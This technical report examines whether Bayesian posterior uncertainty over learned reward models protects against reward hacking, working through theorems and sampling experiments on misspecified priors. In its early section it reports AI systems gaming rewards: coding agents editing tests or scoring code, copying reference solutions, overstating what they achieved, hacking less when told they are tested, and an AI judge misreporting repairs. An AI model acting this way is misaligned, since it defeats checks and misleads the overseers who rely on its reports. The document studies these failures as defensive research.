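# Misspecified priors and the use of Bayesian uncertainty against reward hacking

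## Learned rewards, reward hacking and posterior variance

A reward model is a neural network that estimates, as a single number, how good an answer to a prompt is. Developers fit it to judgments from people or other AI systems, then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for making language models helpful and safe, works this way. Because the score is only an estimate, a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find answers whose scores are too high, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

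One proposed Bayesian defense against reward hacking replaces the single fitted reward model with a probability distribution over many possible ones, and discounts high scores where the plausible models disagree. The distribution depends on assumptions, some of which are usually false. Both theorems and experiments can help determine how much protection remains when they are false.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

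The usual training data are comparisons: a judge sees a prompt x and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, links those picks to scores:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Here r is the reward. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting the network's parameters θ to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible.

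The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer's score changes no probability, and the zero of the scale is arbitrary. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, warns that separately trained models can therefore settle on different zeros and seem to disagree about every answer. Its ensembles need an extra training term that centers their scores. The formula also assumes that one fixed score per answer underlies all the judges' choices, which is a strong assumption about people.

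### Searching for high scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, without any retraining. A common measure of the pressure this puts on the reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The standard formula for best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, is an upper bound on this divergence. It gives about 1.8 for 16 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

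Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, usually to maximize the average learned reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference copy, the model as it was before this training. A larger β penalizes drift from the reference copy more heavily. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's probability under the reference copy by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's learned reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the reward model overrates an answer by two points and β = 0.5, that answer gains a factor of e^4, or about 55, over an equally good answer with an accurate score. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves, but it does not distinguish reward an answer deserves from reward given by mistake.

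*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of reward hacking. After long training against a learned reward, a language model was asked for an example of a company that gives back to the community. It answered with a loop of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The learned reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a stronger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, scored it −0.9. The gap between these scores means little by itself because each scale has its own zero. Better evidence is that the learned score kept climbing during training while the gold score collapsed after a few thousand steps. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and supplied the labels used to train the learned reward model, a proxy with 70 million. This setup can reveal the proxy's errors but not those of the gold model.

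Reward hacking means raising the learned reward by exploiting its errors, without achieving the improvement that the reward should measure. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) typically attributes it to the features that reward models pick up. For instance, length may correlate with quality in the training data but stop doing so under optimization pressure.

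Reward hacking is still common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced ChatGPT's growing fondness for goblins and gremlins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality, which tended to favor answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets audited. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also covers wordiness, flattery, fabricated reasoning and image generation. Many cases now come from coding agents. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that edited the tests or the scoring code, and in *Maco-RL* (2026) models in training copied reference solutions from a project's Git history and build files. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that coding agents also overstated their achievements in ordinary user sessions, and finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack more. Measured rates vary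 widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 20 models on 25 scenarios, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that its results range from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates need careful interpretation, because models may hack less when they are told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it, but in 7% when the prompt mentioned that this was a benchmark of agent behavior.

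Bayesian uncertainty cannot help with much of the reward hacking in coding tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal example of a unit-test reward, a short program that runs the candidate code against a set of tests and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. This reward was not fitted to data, so it has no posterior. Some test suites accept wrong code, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team, distinguishes those cases from ones where the final code passes but the agent obtained it illegitimately, for example by looking up the original fix. The remedies are better tests and cleaner environments, but these are hard to get right. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), an AI judge reported that seven exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one of the repairs.

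### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Where the reward is learned, Bayesian inference offers a way to ask how firmly the data pin it down. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters θ before any comparisons come in. The likelihood says how probable the observed comparisons would be under each setting of θ; for a reward model this is the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplied over all the comparisons. Bayes' rule combines the two:

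posterior(θ) ∝ likelihood(data given θ) × prior(θ).

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes the same method for neural networks in general. A common prior for each parameter is a Gaussian centered on zero with variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision. A large λ represents a strong initial belief that the parameters are close to zero.

Each setting of θ assigns a score to a given answer. The predicted reward is the average of those scores across the posterior. The posterior variance is their variance, and its square root is the standard deviation.

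This spread should capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and could be reduced with more data, rather than noise in the judgments. If two answers are equally good, judges will split evenly between them however many vote, so the next vote stays unpredictable even though more votes make it nearly certain that the difference in reward is zero. Under the standard Bradley–Terry assumptions, as *RewardUQ* notes, all the noise is in the judge's choice, and any remaining uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers instead add noise to the reward itself. Such a reward model can have a wide spread that no amount of data would narrow, and a guard that treats this spread as epistemic would penalize answers for noise rather than for lack of knowledge.

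One case is simple enough to write out. Freeze a language model, let it turn each prompt and answer into a list of numerical features z, and make the reward a weighted sum of those features. A standard approximation to the posterior then gives the answer's reward a standard deviation of

√(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ w d dᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the comparisons, where d is the difference between the two answers' features and w is a weight that is largest, at 1/4, when the model rates the answers equal. H is a running total of evidence. It is large, and the standard deviation small, along directions in which many compared answers differed. If no pair differed along a direction, only λ contributes to H there.

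The judges' verdicts enter this formula only through the weights, so posterior variance depends mostly on which answers were compared. It measures how much data bear on an answer, given the model, but not whether the answer's score is correct.

### The guard and three ways it can fail

The guard replaces the predicted reward with a cautious version:

penalized reward = mean − k × standard deviation.

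A system can optimize the posterior mean reward minus k standard deviations, or accept an answer only if this quantity exceeds a threshold. If the posterior is Gaussian, setting k = 1.64 scores each answer at roughly the 5th percentile of its plausible rewards. Some versions subtract a multiple of the variance instead. Yang and colleagues tried both penalties in best-of-n sampling and reported less reward hacking.

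The looping answer scored 7.1. Suppose an ordinary, decent answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. With k = 1, subtracting the penalty leaves the ordinary answer with 1.5, so the looping answer ranks below it only if its own standard deviation exceeds 5.6. The penalty therefore works only if the posterior is wide at the outputs that a search will find. The width can be wrong in three places.

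The prior has the most influence where data are scarce, and optimization tends to lead there. In the weighted-sum example, a feature direction of length one that no comparison has tested has a standard deviation of 1 when λ = 1 and 0.1 when λ = 100. Under λ = 1, reaching 0.1 would take 396 evenly split comparisons in a direction of the same length. With λ = 100, the guard would therefore treat a direction with no data as if it had been tested by hundreds of comparisons.

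The likelihood can also be misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting describes how the data arose. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it can't reproduce this cycle. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. As comparisons accumulate, the posterior concentrates on that fit, so the reported uncertainty approaches zero while each prediction remains off by 20 percentage points. The posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward when the model fits the data well. If judges reliably favor long answers, the model may fit their choices very well, and the posterior will narrow around a reward for length. The false assumption here is that the judges' choices track quality.

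The posterior must also be approximated, because nobody can compute it exactly for a large neural network. Yang and colleagues used the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable parameter setting and fits a Gaussian to the curvature around it. They applied it only to a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and held the original network fixed, so mistakes in the original network do not themselves add to the posterior variance. The common alternative is to train an ensemble of reward models from different random starts and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Arbel and colleagues describe ensembles as a very rough sampling estimate of the posterior. Ensembles can also miss an error that every member makes, because it causes no disagreement.

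### Temperature and power

Two adjustments to the posterior look alike and do different things. A temperature T acts on the whole posterior, prior included:

posterior_T ∝ (likelihood × prior)^(1/T).

Values below 1 ("cold") sharpen the distribution and values above 1 ("warm") flatten it. Bayesian neural networks often predict better when cold, a finding known as the cold posterior effect. A power η acts on the likelihood alone:

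posterior_η ∝ likelihood^η × prior.

Setting η = 4 is equivalent to counting every comparison four times without changing the prior. Statisticians call η the learning rate, which can be confusing because machine learning uses that term for the step size in training.

For the same weighted-sum example, the table gives the reward's standard deviation along two directions of length one. Judges made 396 evenly split comparisons along one direction and none along the other.

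| Posterior | 396 comparisons | No comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, λ = 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Stronger prior, λ = 100 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Temperature T = 1/4, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Power η = 4, λ = 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

The cold posterior (T = 1/4) and the power posterior (η = 4) are nearly identical where data are plentiful. Where there are no data, the cold posterior still halves the uncertainty, while the power posterior leaves it unchanged. To save computing time, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the weights w from H. This shortcut can also reduce the uncertainty, and in this example it is the same as setting η = 4.

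Notation also varies between papers. *RewardUQ* uses β for the penalty weight and λ for both the prior precision and the KL coefficient. From here on, this report uses λ for the prior precision, β for the KL coefficient and k for the penalty weight, even where a source uses different letters.

For a Gaussian approximation of this kind, changing T leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies every standard deviation by √T. Changing T therefore has the same effect on the guard as rescaling k. For example, T = 1/4 with k = 2 ranks answers exactly as T = 1 with k = 1 does. Changing η, by contrast, changes the posterior's width in familiar regions relative to unfamiliar ones, and it can also move the mean.

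## Theorems: what posterior variance measures when the model is wrong

All of these adjustments start from the width of the standard posterior. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem explains what that width measures when the assumed model is correct and has a fixed number of parameters. As the number of observations n grows, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centered on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter setting that makes the data most probable, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The prior stops mattering, provided it gives some probability to the neighborhood of the true parameter. A 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, then also contains the true value in about 95% of repeated datasets, so the posterior standard deviation is a sound error bar.

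### The limit under a wrong likelihood

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the likelihood is misspecified. The posterior still approaches a Gaussian, and its variance still shrinks like 1/n. It now concentrates on θ*, the setting whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution of the data, P₀:

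θ* = the θ that minimizes KL(P₀ ‖ P_θ).

For a reward model, θ* is the parameter setting that would give the judges' choices the highest average log-probability over an unlimited supply of comparisons like those in the dataset. This definition doesn't require θ* to match the reward the developers wanted, so the posterior variance can shrink to zero around a wrong reward.

The width can also be wrong as a measure of sampling error. Let V be the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at θ*, per observation, and let S be the covariance of its gradient across observations. Then, for large n,

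posterior covariance ≈ V⁻¹ / n,

sampling covariance of the estimate ≈ V⁻¹ S V⁻¹ / n.

The lower formula is the "sandwich" covariance, with S between two copies of V⁻¹. It measures how much the maximum likelihood estimate would vary across repeated datasets. The two formulas agree when the model is correct, because S then equals V, but they can differ in either direction when it is wrong. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the model assumes that observations have variance 1, but their true variance is σ². The 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n on each side of the estimate, while a valid confidence interval would extend 1.96σ/√n. The credible interval therefore contains the true mean only 49% of the time if σ = 3 and almost always if σ = 1/3.

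Preference data can easily produce the overconfident case. Suppose every judgment appears four times in a dataset because four raters copied the same label. The likelihood treats the copies as four independent comparisons, so the posterior standard deviation is half what it should be. Raising the likelihood to the power η = 1/4 would correct this error. In general, though, a single η can match the sandwich covariance only when S is proportional to V, as Tamano and Tomo (2025) note in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*.

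Even the correct sandwich covariance would not fix the guard. The judges whose preferences ran in a cycle are an example. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model predicts 50% for every pair they compare. If the three pairs come up at random and equally often, S equals V, because a prediction of 50% misses by exactly one half whichever answer the judge picks. The posterior and sandwich covariances are then identical, and both shrink to zero around the wrong predictions. Both measure uncertainty about θ*, not the gap between θ* and the truth.

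This gap can be largest in the rare cases that a search is likely to reach. KL divergence averages over the data, so θ* can fit ordinary cases well and rare ones badly, and best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both push toward the tails of the answer distribution. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) give an extreme example in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. When a Gaussian model is fitted to data from another distribution, the posterior settles on the correct mean and standard deviation. Under the model, the chance of landing at least six standard deviations from the mean is about two in a billion, but other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation allow a chance of one in 36, about 14 million times higher. Owhadi and colleagues concede that even a moderate sample from such an extreme distribution would expose the misfit. If the true distribution had a Gaussian-looking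 middle and only somewhat heavier tails, though, the misfit could go unnoticed for a long time.

The limit result does apply to at least one realistic kind of reward model. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (2026) extends the result to models with a log-concave prior and a log-likelihood that is concave in the parameters, without the usual smoothness assumptions. A Bradley–Terry model that is linear in a language model's frozen features, with a Gaussian prior on the weights, meets both conditions.

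### Directions the data do not cover

Kleijn and van der Vaart's theorem requires a single best θ*, with curvature in every direction around it. With reward data, either or both conditions can fail. A small example shows the consequence.

Let the reward be

r = θ₁ · quality + θ₂ · length.

To keep the algebra exact, this example uses numerical ratings instead of comparisons. Each rating equals the reward plus Gaussian noise of variance 4. The dataset has 1,000 ratings, and every rated answer has quality 1 and length 1. The ratings average 2, which shows that θ₁ + θ₂ is close to 2 but not how the sum divides between the two weights. Judges who care only about quality (weights of 2 on quality and 0 on length), judges who like both equally (1 and 1) and judges who dislike length (3 and −1) would all produce the same ratings.

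Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The inverse of the posterior covariance matrix is then

λI + (1000/4) · [1 1; 1 1].

This precision is λ + 500 along the direction (1, 1), where both weights rise together. It is still λ, its value before any ratings, along (1, −1), where one weight rises as the other falls. The prior is the same for both weights, so the posterior mean splits their sum evenly and each weight has mean 500/(500 + λ), or about 1.

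Now suppose a search finds a way to add length t to an answer and nothing else. The predicted gain in reward has

mean = t · 500/(500 + λ) ≈ t,

standard deviation = t · √(1/(2λ) + 1/(2(500 + λ))) ≈ t/√(2λ).

The guard, with k = 1, accepts the padding if the mean minus one standard deviation is above zero.

| Prior precision | Ratings | Mean gain | Standard deviation | Penalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
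| λ = 0.25 | 1,000 | 1.000t | 1.415t | −0.415t |
| λ = 0.25 | 1,000,000 | 1.000t | 1.414t | −0.414t |
| λ = 4 | 1,000 | 0.992t | 0.355t | +0.637t |
| λ = 4 | 1,000,000 | 1.000t | 0.354t | +0.646t |

The guard rejects padding under λ = 0.25 and accepts it under λ = 4. Collecting a thousand times as many ratings of the same kind changes neither decision. The decision switches at about λ = k²/2, which is 1/2 for the penalty weight k = 1 used here, so choosing k sensibly requires knowing λ. If the judges actually care only about quality, padding is worthless, but under λ = 4 the penalized reward keeps rising as the search adds length.

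The statistician Michael Evans recommends checking for prior–data conflict, which occurs when the truth lies in the tails of the prior. His *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews* adds that conclusions depend most heavily on the prior when such a conflict exists. This check could alert a developer that λ = 4 was a poor choice. Under λ = 4, the sum of the weights has a prior standard deviation of 0.71, so the observed value of 2 lies a suspicious 2.8 standard deviations from the prior mean. But if the center of the prior moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and λ stays at 4, the prior predicts a sum of exactly 2, the check passes, and the guard still accepts padding. No test on these ratings can detect the problem, because the decision depends on a direction in which the ratings do not vary.

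Under both priors, the guard rejects padding once it has enough ratings that vary in that direction. After 1,000 added ratings of answers with length 1 and quality 0, from judges who care only about quality, the posterior mean weight on length is no more than about 0.03 under either prior, with a standard deviation of about 0.06.

Jewson (2026) observes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that in models with finitely many parameters, the prior's influence fades as the sample grows, but more data generally does not reduce the problems caused by a misspecified likelihood. The example qualifies the first claim, because the prior's influence fades only along directions that the data cover, and reward hacking often consists in finding directions that they don't.

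### Deleting the length feature

The prior with λ = 0.25 protected the developer only because the model contained a weight for length. If we remove that weight, so that r = θ₁ · quality, and fit the same 1,000 ratings, the posterior for θ₁ has a mean of about 2 and a standard deviation of 0.06 under either prior.

Padding of any length now has a predicted gain of zero with a standard deviation of zero, so the penalty does not reflect any dislike the judges have of long answers. The effect is worse for answers that raise only quality. For one extra unit of quality, the two-weight model with λ = 0.25 predicted a gain of 1 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the guard would have rejected the answer as too uncertain. The smaller model predicts a gain of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.06. If the judges were in fact rewarding only length, with weights of 0 on quality and 2 on length, the true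 gain is zero. That is about 30 standard deviations below the prediction, too far for any ordinary choice of k to correct. A million ratings would cut the standard deviation to 0.002 without reducing the error.

Strictly, the smaller model is not misspecified for these ratings, since θ₁ = 2 describes them perfectly. It is wrong only for answers whose length does not track their quality, and the dataset has none. A test of fit on held-out ratings of the same kind would therefore not detect the error. If quality and length varied somewhat independently in the data, the model would be misspecified and Kleijn and van der Vaart's limit would apply. The estimate of θ₁ would converge to a blend of the two true weights, and its variance would again go to zero.

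Reward models over frozen features have the same limitation. Two answers with the same features get the same mean and standard deviation, however much they differ in ways the features leave out.

### How far nearby models can disagree

Owhadi and colleagues proved that even a nearly correct model can have a completely wrong posterior. They measured the distance between two distributions by total variation, the largest difference in the probabilities that the two assign to any event. Their theorem covers any model whose data come from a continuous range, any number of observations, and any allowed size of perturbation, however small. If the measurements are fine enough, there are perturbed versions of the model whose posterior estimates of a chosen quantity span its whole possible range. Two analysts with almost identical models and the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions.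 A companion theorem gives the same result when the analysts fix only finitely many features of the distribution, such as its first hundred moments. Owhadi and colleagues call this property brittleness.

Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, reproduced the mechanism in a simple setting. Each θ between 0 and 1 stands for a smooth distribution on the unit interval with mean θ, and the prior on θ is uniform. Four observations, at 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, give a posterior mean of 0.26, close to the true value of 0.30. They then cut a tiny notch at each of the four points in every distribution with θ below 0.99, so that its density there is zero. The notches can be arbitrarily narrow, so each distribution barely changes. But the four observations are now impossible unless θ is at least 0.99, so the posterior mean jumps to the top of the range, even though the chance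 of four points at or below 0.40, given θ = 0.99, is about 10⁻³⁸.

Wallstrom and Higdon accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. They argue that nobody could know where to cut the notches before seeing the data, or would believe in them afterward. Evans objects that the class of priors is too large. If it includes a prior that puts all its weight on an extreme answer, the posterior conclusions will include that answer whatever the data are. Evans also points out that real measurements have finite precision, so continuous distributions are a convenience and results that depend on unlimited precision need caution.

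In reply to the complaint about notches, Owhadi and colleagues argued that robust Bayesian analysis looks for the worst prior given the data, so its worst priors always depend on the data. They also calculated an example to show that the problem is a matter of degree. In it, every model under consideration must give the observed data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. At α = 1, all the models make the data equally probable, so nothing can be learned and the highest possible posterior estimate stays at its prior value of 0.5. At α = 2 it rises to 0.8, and at α = 10 to about 0.99. Learning requires models that differ in how probable they make the data, and the same differences let a small perturbation change the result greatly.

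The dispute later narrowed when Owhadi and Scovel discussed it with the statistician Christian Hennig in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), a blog post updating their work. Hennig saw little reason to worry about priors that a sensible analyst would avoid. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that a prior covering every neighborhood of a bounded parameter space is robust if the model is correct. But they replied that if the model is misspecified, their results suggest that even a smooth and reasonable prior is not robust, to a degree that depends on the size of the misspecification. They had also granted in *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) that brittleness does not seem to come mainly from Bayesian methods and holds more generally.

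Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proved that a small enough change in the prior or the log-likelihood changes the posterior by at most a constant times as much. This is compatible with the result of Owhadi and colleagues, which looks like the opposite, because the two results measure changes in the likelihood differently. Owhadi and colleagues compare models across all the data that might have been observed, so a notch at four points is a tiny change. Sprungk holds the observed data fixed and averages the change in the log-likelihood over the prior, which makes the same notch enormous.

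The brittleness theorems are weak evidence about reward models. A comparison has two possible outcomes, and Owhadi and colleagues count Bayesian inference as robust when the number of outcomes is finite. A judge's 70% chance of preferring A cannot drop to nearly zero without a large change in the distribution for that pair. However, reward models are not fully exempt, because almost every pair of answers in a preference dataset occurs only once. A perturbed model could change the judges' behavior on exactly those pairs and still match the original almost everywhere else. Wallstrom and Higdon's objection applies fully to such a model. The quality-and-length example is a more serious warning because both of its priors are ordinary ones that a developer might use.

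### What the theorems leave open for large networks

Asymptotic theorems describe what happens as data accumulate while the model stays the same size, but large networks have far more parameters than their datasets have comparisons. *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (Katsevich, 2023) studies the case where the number of parameters d grows with the number of observations n. It shows that for generalized linear models, which include a Bradley–Terry model over fixed features, the Gaussian limit holds when n is much larger than d², apart from a factor that depends on the model. Earlier proofs needed n to be much larger than d³. With 4,096 features, a common width for language models of seven or eight billion parameters, d² is about 17 million comparisons, more than most public preference datasets contain. For all the weights of the 70-million-parameter proxy that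 Yang and colleagues used, d² would be about 5 × 10¹⁵, and the proof doesn't cover full networks anyway. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the Gaussian approximation may still hold with less data, though this theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that the model is correct.

Networks violate the other conditions more directly. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but leaves every prediction the same, so a best setting θ* is almost never unique. Many other changes to the weights barely affect the predictions on the training data, which leaves directions with almost no curvature. *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews simulations with model classes that are not closed under mixing. In these, the posterior settled on a mixture of members that fit the data better than any one of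 them, rather than on the single KL-closest member. Averaging the predicted probabilities of two networks does not usually give a network of the same size, so the same could happen with networks.

*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates near the KL-closest points in the support of the prior, even when the parameter has infinitely many dimensions. This result describes where the posterior concentrates, but the guard against reward hacking also depends on how wide the posterior is at particular answers.

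Sprungk's stability bound also holds in any number of dimensions, but it quickly becomes uninformative as parameters are added. It states that the total variation distance between two posteriors is at most 2/Z times the distance between their priors, where Z is the average likelihood under the prior, scaled so that the highest possible likelihood is 1. If the data have cut one parameter's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, Z is at best about 0.1, and a 1% change in the prior could move the posterior by up to 20%. With ten such parameters, Z is about 10⁻¹⁰, and the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance. Sprungk shows that the posterior itself, and not just the bound, becomes more sensitive as data accumulate, since a slight change to the prior near the best-fitting parameter can then shift the whole posterior.

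The guarantees therefore mostly do not apply to large networks, but the counterexamples do. A network's final layer is a weighted sum of features. If two features always moved together in the training data, the prior on their weights determines how the guard treats an answer where they diverge. Researchers must compute or sample the posterior to find out how often this happens and how wide a network's posterior is at unfamiliar answers.

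## Sampling experiments: temperature, data augmentation and the prior

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups used large amounts of computing time to sample the posteriors of neural networks that classify images and text. They mainly wanted to know which temperature gives the best predictions on test data that resemble the training data. This question is narrower than whether a posterior is wide in the right places, but the answers and the disputes about them show how ordinary choices of prior and likelihood can make a posterior too wide or too narrow.

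### The cold posterior effect

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) sampled the weights of two networks. The first was ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small photographs in ten classes. The second was a CNN-LSTM that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Both had a Gaussian prior with precision λ = 1 on every weight.

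Their sampler used Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent. Let U(θ) be the negative logarithm of the likelihood times the prior. The simplest version repeats the step

θ ← θ − (ε/2) ∇U(θ) + √(εT) · noise,

where ε is a small step size and the noise is standard Gaussian. Over a long run with small steps, the sampler visits parameter settings in proportion to e^(−U/T), which is the posterior at temperature T. At T = 0 the noise disappears and only gradient descent remains. Wenzel and colleagues added momentum, estimated each gradient from a small batch of examples, and shrank the step size in repeated cycles. They saved one network at the end of each cycle and averaged the predictions of 27 networks for CIFAR-10 and seven for IMDB.

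At T = 1, the averaged predictions were correct for 88.2% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 92.22% for ordinary training of the same network. Temperatures below 1/10 clearly improved accuracy, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged networks beat ordinary training. On IMDB, accuracy was 81.95% at T = 1 and highest at temperatures between about 0.01 and 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues also found temperatures below 1 in many earlier papers, in one case because of a programming mistake. They knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

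If the data come from the assumed prior and likelihood, predictions at T = 1 are the best possible on average. A gain from cooling therefore suggests a fault in the prior, the likelihood or the sampling. Wenzel and colleagues thought their sampling was accurate enough. In a correct simulation the momentum has a known distribution, and 98.9% of the values measured on CIFAR-10 fell inside an interval that should hold 99%. They also estimated that even an infinite number of sampled networks at T = 1 would perform worse than a cold posterior. On very small networks with data generated from the prior, T = 1 performed best, as expected from the theory.

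The prior seemed a more likely cause. When Wenzel and colleagues drew random networks from it, a typical network assigned nearly all CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. The cold posterior effect also grew stronger as they made a simpler type of network wider or deeper.

Statisticians questioned both the sampling and the model. In a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, Yuling Yao (2020) objected that the sampler left out the usual correction for simulation error. Yao also wanted to see whether several independent runs reached the same distribution. But even perfect samples would reflect the model's faults. Developers had tuned these architectures for ordinary training, which looks for one good parameter setting, and the same choices may not suit an average over many settings.

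Yao had seen something similar in a linear regression with 100 observations and 20 coefficients. The exact posterior predicted worse than an approximation that was too narrow, although the regression model was correct. Yao suggested that the narrow approximation had acted like a stronger prior, and recommended choosing an informative prior instead of tuning a temperature. In a comment, a reader made the same criticism of the work on networks, saying that Wenzel and colleagues had fixed the scale of the prior in advance instead of letting the data help determine it for each layer. Wenzel and colleagues had tried scaling each layer's prior to its number of inputs, but the effect remained. In a postscript, Gelman agreed that the full posterior would be the best choice if the model were correct, but added that no model is ever correct.

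### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo without augmentation

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to address the doubts about sampling. HMC is a much slower method that converges on the exact posterior if it runs for long enough. It treats U(θ) as a landscape in which probable parameter settings lie low. It gives an imaginary particle a random push, simulates its path across the landscape in many small steps, and proposes the end point as the next sample. The particle's total energy should stay constant, so any change ΔH measures the simulation error. HMC accepts the proposal with probability min(1, e^(−ΔH)) and otherwise repeats the previous sample.

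This is the correction that Yao had found missing. It takes a lot of computation because every step requires the gradient over the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, each sample took about 70,000 steps. The full run used 512 specialized processors and as much computation as 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

Izmailov and colleagues also turned off data augmentation, which Wenzel and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10. Augmentation creates altered copies of the training images, for example by flipping or shifting them, and gives each copy the original's label. Without it, HMC at T = 1 classified 89.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 83.44% for ordinary training and 88.49% for an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. On IMDB, T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood of the six temperatures Izmailov and colleagues compared, which ranged from 0.03 to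 10.

On CIFAR-10, they did not repeat this temperature comparison with HMC. Instead, they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code and found that the cold posterior effect disappeared when they switched off augmentation. The original paper already contained some evidence for this. In a version without augmentation or batch normalization, cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.019 raised accuracy only from 87.1% to 87.8% and did not improve the log-likelihood.

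HMC was more accurate than ordinary training only when neither used data augmentation. Its 89.64% accuracy is below the 92.22% that Wenzel and colleagues got from ordinary training with augmentation, although the comparison is rough because Izmailov and colleagues used about a fifth fewer training images. Giving up augmentation for a better-behaved posterior may therefore lower accuracy more than the posterior raises it.

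The HMC samples were also imperfect. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains and compared them with a standard convergence test. About 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and 98% on IMDB passed. For some of the weights, though, the chains were clearly sampling different distributions. Chains that agree on test data could still disagree on inputs unlike any in the dataset.

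### How augmentation miscounts the evidence

A developer who makes K altered copies of every image must decide how much evidence those copies contain before applying Bayes' rule. They are not K independent observations, because a person labeled only the original image. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, note that an image can be rotated by infinitely many angles, so counting every copy as new data would overwhelm the prior completely. But the copies do contain some information, since they show the network that a flipped image of an otter still shows an otter.

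In practice, samplers usually count all the copies of an image as one observation, as Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, showed. At each step the sampler picks one random copy of an image and uses its gradient. Over many steps, the contribution of that image to the log-likelihood averages out to

(1/K) · Σ log p(label given copy j), summed over the K copies.

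The likelihood of each of the K augmented copies is raised to the power η = 1/K, so that together they count as one observation. If the copies contain more evidence than one observation, this posterior is too wide. Setting η = 1 treats the copies as independent and makes the posterior too narrow.

Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculated the correct power for a simple problem, estimating the mean μ of a Gaussian. Each original observation has variance σ² around μ, and each copy adds its own independent noise with variance s². Copies of the same original share its error, so the average of K copies has variance

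σ² + s²/K.

A calculation that treats the copies as independent gives (σ² + s²)/K instead. Dividing the correct variance by this one gives

T* = (s² + Kσ²) / (s² + σ²).

Raising the likelihood of the copies to the power η = 1/T* gives exactly the correct posterior. If the copies are identical, s² is zero and T* = K, so together they count as one observation. As the added noise grows, the copies have less in common, and T* approaches 1.

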